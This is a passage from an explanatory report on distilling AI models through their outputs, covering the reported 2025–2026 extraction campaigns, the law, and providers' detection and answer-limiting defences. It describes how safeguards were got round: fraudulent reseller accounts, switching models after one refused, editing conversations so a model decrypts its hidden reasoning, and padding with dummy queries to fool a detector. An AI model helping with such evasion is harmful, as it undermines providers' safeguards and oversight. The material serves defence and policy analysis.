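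A convincing test would need a control group trained without the teacher. Reinforcement learning on harmless coding tasks can also improve a student's general reasoning, so some of the dangerous capability might appear anyway. Penligent, a security-software vendor, describes a small July 2026 test in which the company CTGT used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. A second version of gpt-oss-120b, trained with hints it had generated itself, did nearly as well, so most of the gain didn't require a stronger teacher. Finance is very different from biology or cyberattacks, but the same control would show how much of a dangerous capability comes from the copied answers.

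### What limits a copy

How closely a student can match its teacher depends largely on the student's base model. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use what it knows, but a few thousand answers can't replace the broad knowledge gained from pretraining. Liang and colleagues compare tasks by dividing the student's score by the teacher's. They call this ratio fidelity, although it measures relative performance rather than how often the two models agree. After LoRD, the student's score on Czech translation had more than doubled, but the ratio was still 0.80. For PIQA it was 0.95, partly because the student was already fairly good. They found that a student could easily learn to convert data into text almost as well as the teacher, while translation improved a lot but remained well behind because it requires more knowledge.

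A student learns most reliably about the kinds of questions in its training data, as Gudibande and colleagues found with chatbots and Tamber and colleagues found with encoders. A copier can send more varied queries, but each one costs money and increases the risk of detection. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, links the quality of a copy to both the number of outputs and the computing power available for training.

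A student also copies its teacher's mistakes, because the loss rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the answer is right. Griot and colleagues kept only reasoning traces that led to correct answers, which works for mathematics or for code with automatic tests but is much harder for legal advice or historical analysis. Even in mathematics, a trace can contain faulty reasoning and still end with the right number.

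Training on another model's answers can make a student worse. In *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, researchers trained several students on outputs from Llama-8B, and the students' performance fell. A little further training on ordinary chat answers that each student had written before the experiment usually restored it. The researchers concluded that the students had kept their abilities but picked up an unsuitable reasoning format. A copier could easily make the same repair, so the drop in performance is weak protection against copying.

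Some skills need practice as well as examples. The teacher's transcripts mostly show what to do after the teacher's own earlier steps, but the student will make different mistakes and has to recover from them. If a student gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't correct errors, it will complete a 20-step task in 82% of attempts and a 200-step task in 13%. Better imitation raises the per-step accuracy but doesn't teach the student to recover. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because the student is trained on the results of its own actions. DeepSeek's paper reports that reinforcement learning after distillation brought significant further gains.

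This kind of practice requires tasks, software environments and a way to score the results, which can cost more than collecting answers. The teacher can help create these too. Anthropic reports that outside labs used Claude to write tasks and solutions, implement tests and reconstruct the programming environments developers had worked in. A student that learns from test results can surpass its teacher, since a program can reward a correct solution that the teacher never found.

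### Whether the safeguards are lost

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer when another lab distils it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a copy can have the original's capabilities without its safety measures. Some safeguards can't transfer because they are separate from the model that writes the answers. These include identity checks, account bans and classifiers that block dangerous requests. A student trained on the answers has none of them unless its developer builds them.

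Refusals that the teacher has learned are different, because they can appear in the training data. Liang and colleagues deliberately copied GPT-3.5-turbo's responses to prompts from two safety datasets. On one dataset, the student's average toxicity score fell from 14.2 before training to 8.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 6.5 with LoRD. On the other, it fell from 7.9 to 4.9 and 3.6 respectively, although LoRD slightly raised the scores for profanity and severe toxicity. Gudibande and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than their base models did.

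Safe behaviour can therefore transfer to a copy, at least when the training examples contain it. But toxicity software measures offensive language, not whether an answer would help someone do harm. A polite and accurate guide to breaking into a computer would get a low toxicity score. Neither experiment shows that a copy would refuse to write such a guide. Someone who doesn't want the copy to refuse requests can also remove refusals from the examples before training.

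A student model trained on harmless exchanges may not learn the teacher's restrictions. In the CTGT experiment, the student learned financial reasoning but showed no statistically significant sign of the teacher's selective responses on a separate set of sensitive prompts. Penligent warns against treating this as a general rule, because other researchers have seen students pick up hidden traits from apparently unrelated text, including lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues described that effect in 2025 and found it mainly when the teacher and student shared the same base model. An outside copier will usually have a different base model, so the effect is unlikely to preserve a commercial model's safeguards.

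Copying can also weaken any safeguards the student already has. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless examples can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. If a distilled model complies with a request that its teacher refuses, it may have failed to learn the teacher's refusals, lost its own, or never had any. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the teacher, and the student before and after distillation, on the same harmful requests, and by training another copy of the student on a similar amount of harmless text from a different source.

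## The extraction campaigns reported in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2026, American developers and three US agencies have accused eight Chinese companies of training models on American models' answers without permission. The published details make large-scale collection likely in several of these cases, but it is far less clear how much the answers improved the companies' models.

### Who accused whom

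OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI made the accusation in a letter to the US House committee on competition with China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese companies were using networks of unauthorised resellers to get round its controls.

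On the same day, Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025. It describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. In *Google*, a news summary of the report, Paganini (2026) notes that private companies and researchers had tried to copy models, while state hacking groups had not breached any.

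Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, says that campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June.

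The US government had by then made accusations too. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reported that the White House science office issued a memorandum in April alleging "coordinated campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On 22 July, Johnson (2026) reported a senior official's claim that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

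Three more accounts followed in September. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) that accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. Anthropic's September report on misuse described campaigns by seven laboratories. Five of them also appear in the advisory, and the other two are the phone maker Xiaomi and the software company SenseTime. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models.

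The table lists the accusations against named companies that came with a count, a period or both. Anthropic's September report gave neither for SenseTime and MiniMax. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Reported scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million exchanges |
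| | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | "largest known" |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million exchanges |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million exchanges |
| | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 exchanges |
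| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 requests |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Six companies | late 2024 to mid-2026 | "millions of exchanges" |

These counts can't meaningfully be added together, because Anthropic's June and September accounts of Alibaba overlap by about five weeks and the agencies' figure may include exchanges that the companies had already reported. Anthropic's five September counts also cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, which distorts comparisons between the companies. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but its daily average was about 250,000 exchanges, compared with about 860,000 for DeepSeek.

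### Resold access and many accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the accused companies would have needed a way around its restrictions. According to Anthropic and the agencies, they mostly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which run many accounts under false identities. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

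The companies were mainly interested in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Zhipu also wanted cybersecurity skills. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Some operators also obtained reasoning that the providers had meant to keep hidden.

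A laboratory can get a model's answers from other users' conversations instead of querying the model directly. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. It also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and infers that MiniMax did so to collect customers' exchanges.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, collected its answers and returned them as if their own models had written them. If this is true, it was also a serious breach of privacy. Anthropic reports that the forwarded material included live passwords for a Russian government database and details of a police case-management system in China. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

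### What outsiders can check

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, data attached to each request and details of the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same operators. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's product plans.

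These claims are specific, and Anthropic would risk embarrassment if they were false. But it has not published the underlying records, so nobody outside the company can test whether another explanation fits them. It has good reasons to withhold the records, which contain customers' data and would help operators avoid detection next time.

Shared resellers make attribution harder. Some accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An error in separating the traffic would change the number of requests attributed to each company, even if all three had taken part.

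OpenAI was more cautious about the July campaign. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the activity, but did not know whether all of the more than 4,000 users belonged to one operation. It also said the 16,000 requests were attempts that had not necessarily worked.

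Several organisations have made similar accusations, which makes the accusations somewhat more credible, but their evidence isn't fully independent. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and other laboratories, so the agencies may partly be repeating what the companies told them. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but don't include the records that connect them to either company.

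The public accounts also differ on Moonshot's use of Fable 5. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from the model to train Kimi K3, much as the White House official had claimed in July. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu. In the report's ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic, the vast majority of requests went to Opus models. The government may have evidence that Anthropic left out, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the agencies' claim about Fable.

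### Errors in the advisory's dates

The advisory's entry on DeepSeek can't be right as written. It gives a period from late 2024 to mid-2025 and lists 12 American models whose outputs it says DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but most of the other models were not. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Three of the listed models came out after the stated period ended: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

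DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant these but given too early an end date for the period. In that case the list could be accurate for the later versions. It still doesn't support the idea that Claude's answers produced the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

The entry on Moonshot has oddities too. It lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without deceiving anyone. These oddities suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, and readers should be wary of relying on any single entry, but they don't show that the campaigns did not happen.

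### What an exchange count measures

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the number of exchanges measures traffic, and some of that traffic may not have become training data. An exchange might instead be one small step in a long programming task, a grade for another model's answer or a reply passed on to a paying customer.

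The number of usable examples is smaller than the number of exchanges, by an unknown amount. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu. Most of them cleaned up material that Zhipu had already collected, and 770,609 passed through the part of its system that processed extracted reasoning. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days but may have saved only some of the replies. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its training systems.

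Even a small fraction of the exchanges could be enough, though. DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, equal to roughly 0.5% of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The reported volumes are easily large enough to matter, but only the companies themselves could run the controlled test needed to measure the gain.

Without such a test, people close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that it is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters did not name any of the three.

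If Chinese releases slowed after American providers tightened their defences, that would suggest the answers had been important. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, had been due in November and was late. But the US restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that same month, which could also explain the delay.

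Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation and limits on computing affect different stages of development. He expects the defences to slow updates to existing models soon, because they affect fine-tuning, and the computing limits to have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, distillation mainly helps these companies improve their models between major releases.

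### Denials and the charge of hypocrisy

Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture. In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the newspaper reported on the June accusation.

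On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

Chinese officials took a softer line in private. US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the regulators defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no firm commitments.

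Both sides agree that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" and points out that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to false accounts, access from countries where it does not sell Claude, and training a competitor without permission. The ministry's reply doesn't address those objections, because a common technique can still use improperly obtained data.

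Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of more than seven million pirated books. When Computer Weekly published its article, music publishers were suing the company for another $3 billion, and OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from what they were condemning, but none of them had answered by the time it published.

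The comparison weakens the companies' claim to be victims of theft, though it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic has argued in court that training on copyrighted books and songs is fair use because it transforms them. A company that trains on Claude's answers could make a similar argument, but it would still have broken its contract if it had accepted Anthropic's terms.

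### What Chinese documents show

Some of the best evidence is public and comes from Chinese researchers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and reported its findings in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe people using American models to answer questions and write code, then training smaller Chinese models on the output.

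The examples are much smaller than the alleged campaigns. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced companies. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

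Anyone can read these papers, so readers don't have to trust an American company's records. The papers show that training on American models' answers was an established and openly reported practice in China. They don't confirm the secret accounts or the millions of exchanges, and a published experiment with 5,000 answers is quite different from a covert commercial operation.

The review is also relevant to the agencies' claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to copy American models. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. That suggests the rules were unclear in China too.

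### The law as of December 2026

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A provider's clearest protection is its contract with customers. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A provider can close the account of anyone who breaks these terms, or sue them. But a lawsuit is of little use against a customer who signed up under a false identity, and a company that bought recorded conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

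American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets offer another route, though the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts they are strong enough to stop coordinated, industrial-scale extraction. Trade-secret law, for example, generally allows people to study a product they obtained honestly and work out how it was made. A provider would probably have to argue that the false accounts made the study dishonest.

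The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April. It would require the government to assess foreign extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) explains that it would also authorise sanctions and additions to the Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to export controlled goods to organisations on that list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*.

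The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but thinks it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Each company writes its own terms, so a provider could widen what counts as an attack by changing them.

The bill had apparently gone no further by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three China measures to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). All three concern chips and the equipment to make them. If the distillation bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

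A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. Its sponsors introduced it on 22 October, and the House referred it to the science committee, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, and Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that the definition would need to exclude ordinary sharing around open models.

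The government could act without a new law. IAPS recommends that it consider using the Entity List and a 2022 act on the theft of American intellectual property. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

As of early December, Washington doesn't appear to have used either against the accused companies over distillation. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that it considered putting DeepSeek on the Entity List earlier in the year, over the company's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian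 companies to the list on 23 November. They included Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips, but no laboratory accused of distillation. Alibaba is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies.

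## Detecting extraction and limiting what answers give away

Lawsuits and sanctions come too late to stop a campaign that lasts a few weeks, so providers depend mainly on their own controls. These controls apply from the time someone opens an account until the answer leaves the server.

### Accounts and quotas

A provider can check a customer's identity before granting access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance and subscriptions with usage out of proportion to the plan.

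Quotas limit how much one account can collect, but they mostly raise the extractor's costs. At 1,000 answers a day, one account would need more than two years to collect 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. A network of 1,000 accounts could collect them in less than a day.

Providers can also charge for blocked requests. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic has billed customers for some of these since 24 September 2026, even when they received no answer. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but honest customers also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake.

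### Unnatural distances between queries

*PRADA* (2018) describes an early detector that looks for signs of extraction in the queries. At the time, many attackers copied image classifiers by starting with a few real images and generating altered versions of them. The detector measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the classifier put in the same category. It assumes that an ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, whereas a mixture of real and generated images tends to break that pattern.

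PRADA checks the fit with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which gives a score close to 1 when the numbers resemble a normal distribution. For example, the distances 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 score about 0.98, while 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9, which form two clusters, score about 0.68. PRADA raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, which the provider has to set using examples of normal traffic.

An attacker can hide the pattern by adding dummy queries that fill the gaps in the distribution. In one attack on a traffic-sign classifier, hiding 6,680 useful queries took 41,160 dummy ones. Depending on the model and the attack, the attacker needed three to ten times as many dummy queries as original ones. *PRADA* treats these figures as a lower bound on the extra queries needed to evade detection.

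Later attacks evaded PRADA's test without dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated an attack that sent pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits. The pictures came from an ordinary dataset, so the distances between them looked natural, and PRADA could not reliably separate them from benign queries.

A similar test for language models could measure the distances between the embeddings of prompts, but it would need a fairly long series of prompts from one source. In the July campaign against OpenAI, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, or about four each, which is too few to show a user's normal distribution. If a reseller mixes an extractor's requests with those of other customers, the other customers' requests also serve as dummy queries at no extra cost.

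### Looking across accounts

Providers look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic has seen variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. It also found that accounts in DeepSeek's traffic shared payment methods and had synchronised timing.

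Investigators can use a pattern found in a few accounts to find the others in the same operation. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI traced related prompts to more than 15,000 users. The activity began on 1 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July, almost four weeks later.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, concluded from the public reports that providers probably recognised such groups only in hindsight. Anthropic has since said that it often bans accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. That figure can only cover campaigns that Anthropic noticed.

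### Why most alarms can be wrong

Extractors are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to extractors. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts:

extractors flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
honest accounts flagged = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
share of flags that are right = 950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

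If the provider banned every flagged account, it would lose more than ten honest customers for each extractor.

A second, independent check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave about 903 extractors and 100 honest customers, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, the two checks' errors would probably overlap. For example, a university group that generates thousands of practice problems might look suspicious for both its volume and its repetitive prompts.

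Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company's claim of "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%". In the example, a rate of exactly 0.1% per account would produce 999 false alarms, and 49% of the flags would be correct.

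The newspaper doesn't say whether the rate applies to accounts or requests, and the difference matters. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of honest requests and its errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal. That might be acceptable if a refusal only made the request fail, but a single refusal would be a poor basis for closing an account.

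### How far detection can go

Any detector that works only from the content of queries has a mathematical limit. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest customer sends query x, and Q(x) the probability that an extractor does. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' query distributions ranges from 0, when the groups send the same mix of queries, to 1, when they have no queries in common. For any test based on a single query, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. With n independent queries from the same account, the gap is at most n × TV.

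Suppose 10% of honest requests and 12% of an extractor's requests ask for detailed reasoning, and the requests are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of request is then 0.02. If each account sends four requests, a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so no test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch more than 9% of extractors.

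Pooling requests across accounts makes the extractor easier to detect. Among 16,000 requests from honest users, about 1,600 would be for detailed reasoning, with a typical random variation of 38. The extractor's 16,000 would include about 1,920, which is far outside that range. But the provider must first work out which accounts belong together, which an extractor with many accounts tries to prevent.

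Pooling doesn't help if TV is zero. An extractor who buys recordings of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, gets answers to queries that honest customers sent. Those queries are ordinary use, so analyzing their content can't reveal the extraction. The provider would have to rely on other evidence, such as payment records or the reseller's network.

Legitimate work can also look like extraction. The Frontier Model Forum says that every extraction method it lists has benign uses, such as asking a model to grade answers or critique a chain of reasoning. CNAS notes that OpenAI itself has offered business customers tools for training custom models by distillation. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a request for a proof, which could come from a mathematician or from someone collecting training data, so an answer that left out steps would hinder both.

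### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Since some extractors will get through, providers also limit what an answer contains, for example by restricting logits and summarising the model's reasoning.

Javaheri and colleagues tested how well reasoning summaries protect a model against a copier who follows distillation with reinforcement learning. They summarised an open model's reasoning on mathematics problems, had a weak model expand the summaries into approximate traces, and trained a student with 3 billion parameters on those traces. Before reinforcement learning, this student did worse than one trained on the original traces. Afterwards, the two did about equally well on the harder tests, and both beat a student trained without distillation.

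The results were similar with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Reinforcement learning needs a student that sometimes solves hard problems. The reconstructed traces were apparently good enough to get the student to that point, even though they were not faithful copies.

All these experiments used small student models and mathematics problems. Summaries may protect more of a model's ability on long, difficult tasks, since exact traces kept some advantage over summaries in OpenAI's cybersecurity study.

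The encrypted reasoning traces that customers send back with each request created another weakness. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers fed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The provider's system decrypted the reasoning for the model, so the researchers did not have to break the encryption. They tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July 2026. After the companies had acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks.

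Anthropic has since tied the encrypted reasoning to its original conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some users had edited the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block of reasoning are unchanged. If they have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the affected reasoning and continue with the request.

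The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. An extractor with older accounts can therefore avoid the check on those four models. On four of the six models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, so transcripts are less useful to an extractor who moves them to a new account after a ban.

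OpenAI made similar changes with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* from IT之家. If a user edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse extraction requests and uses classifiers to check prompts and outputs.

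### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure

OpenAI reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. In a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKdiario.

OpenAI ran the tests with six attacker models that could only query the target and adapted their attacks to its responses. Adaptive attacks are a much better test than a fixed list of old prompts. But the published rates are averages over the six attackers, so they don't show how well the best one did. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two measurements, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

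The test also covered only one way to copy a model. A copier can still train on the visible answers, the summaries and the model's use of tools, and the test did not measure how much a student model would learn from them. It tested individual attacks, so it does not show whether OpenAI would catch a network of thousands of accounts. The results also may not apply everywhere that customers can use the models, because in late September OpenAI still had to bring the versions hosted by its partners up to the same level of protection.

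Even a 0.2% success rate still allows large-scale extraction with enough attempts. If that rate held in real use, 32 of 16,000 attempts would succeed, compared with 8,640 at the old rate. Of a million attempts, 2,000 would succeed, so providers still need quotas and bans to limit the number of attempts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" from real traffic that the company's new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This is more relevant to actual campaigns than a laboratory test, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some operators switched to a less visible method, the measured amount would fall even though they were still collecting data. Clubic notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will last.

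Some extractors may have moved to another provider. IBTimes UK cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its controls. The claim comes from anonymous sources, and neither the accused companies nor OpenAI had confirmed it.

### The price for customers and researchers

Hidden reasoning makes errors harder for developers to trace, and it also hinders research. Researchers can't check whether a summary leaves out something important because they can't see the original reasoning, and results from open models may not apply to a commercial one. However, Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries benefit users by helping to prevent leaks of passwords and access keys.

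Anthropic's new check also affects software that edits conversations for ordinary reasons. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary, and some add reminders or change the available tools midway. Their developers may have to rewrite the code that makes these edits. They can have the reasoning removed instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model generates. Anthropic has created its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, which should reduce the work.

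Anthropic has accepted costs as well. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks involved.

### Answers that make poor training data

Some researchers have tried to leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher chooses each token, favoring tokens that the teacher gives a high probability but that would make a student worse if it trained on them.

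The provider doesn't know which student a copier will use, so it substitutes a small model of its own, the proxy. Let θ_P be the proxy's weights and ℓ its loss on a set of test problems. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ_P) is the direction in which changing the weights makes the proxy worse most quickly. The provider computes g once and stores a second copy of the proxy that it has moved a small distance ε in that direction. For each possible next token x, it then calculates

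Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ_P + εg) − log p(x; θ_P)] / ε

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to x after the text so far. If Δ(x) is positive, the worsened proxy finds the token more likely than the original proxy does. To a first approximation, training the original proxy on that token would move it towards the worsened one. The teacher, with weights θ_T, therefore samples from

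P(x) = (1/Z) exp[log p(x; θ_T)/τ + λΔ(x)]

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B a probability of 0.4, with Δ = −1 for A and +1 for B. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.6 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.364 and 0.4 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.659. The teacher now picks B 64% of the time.

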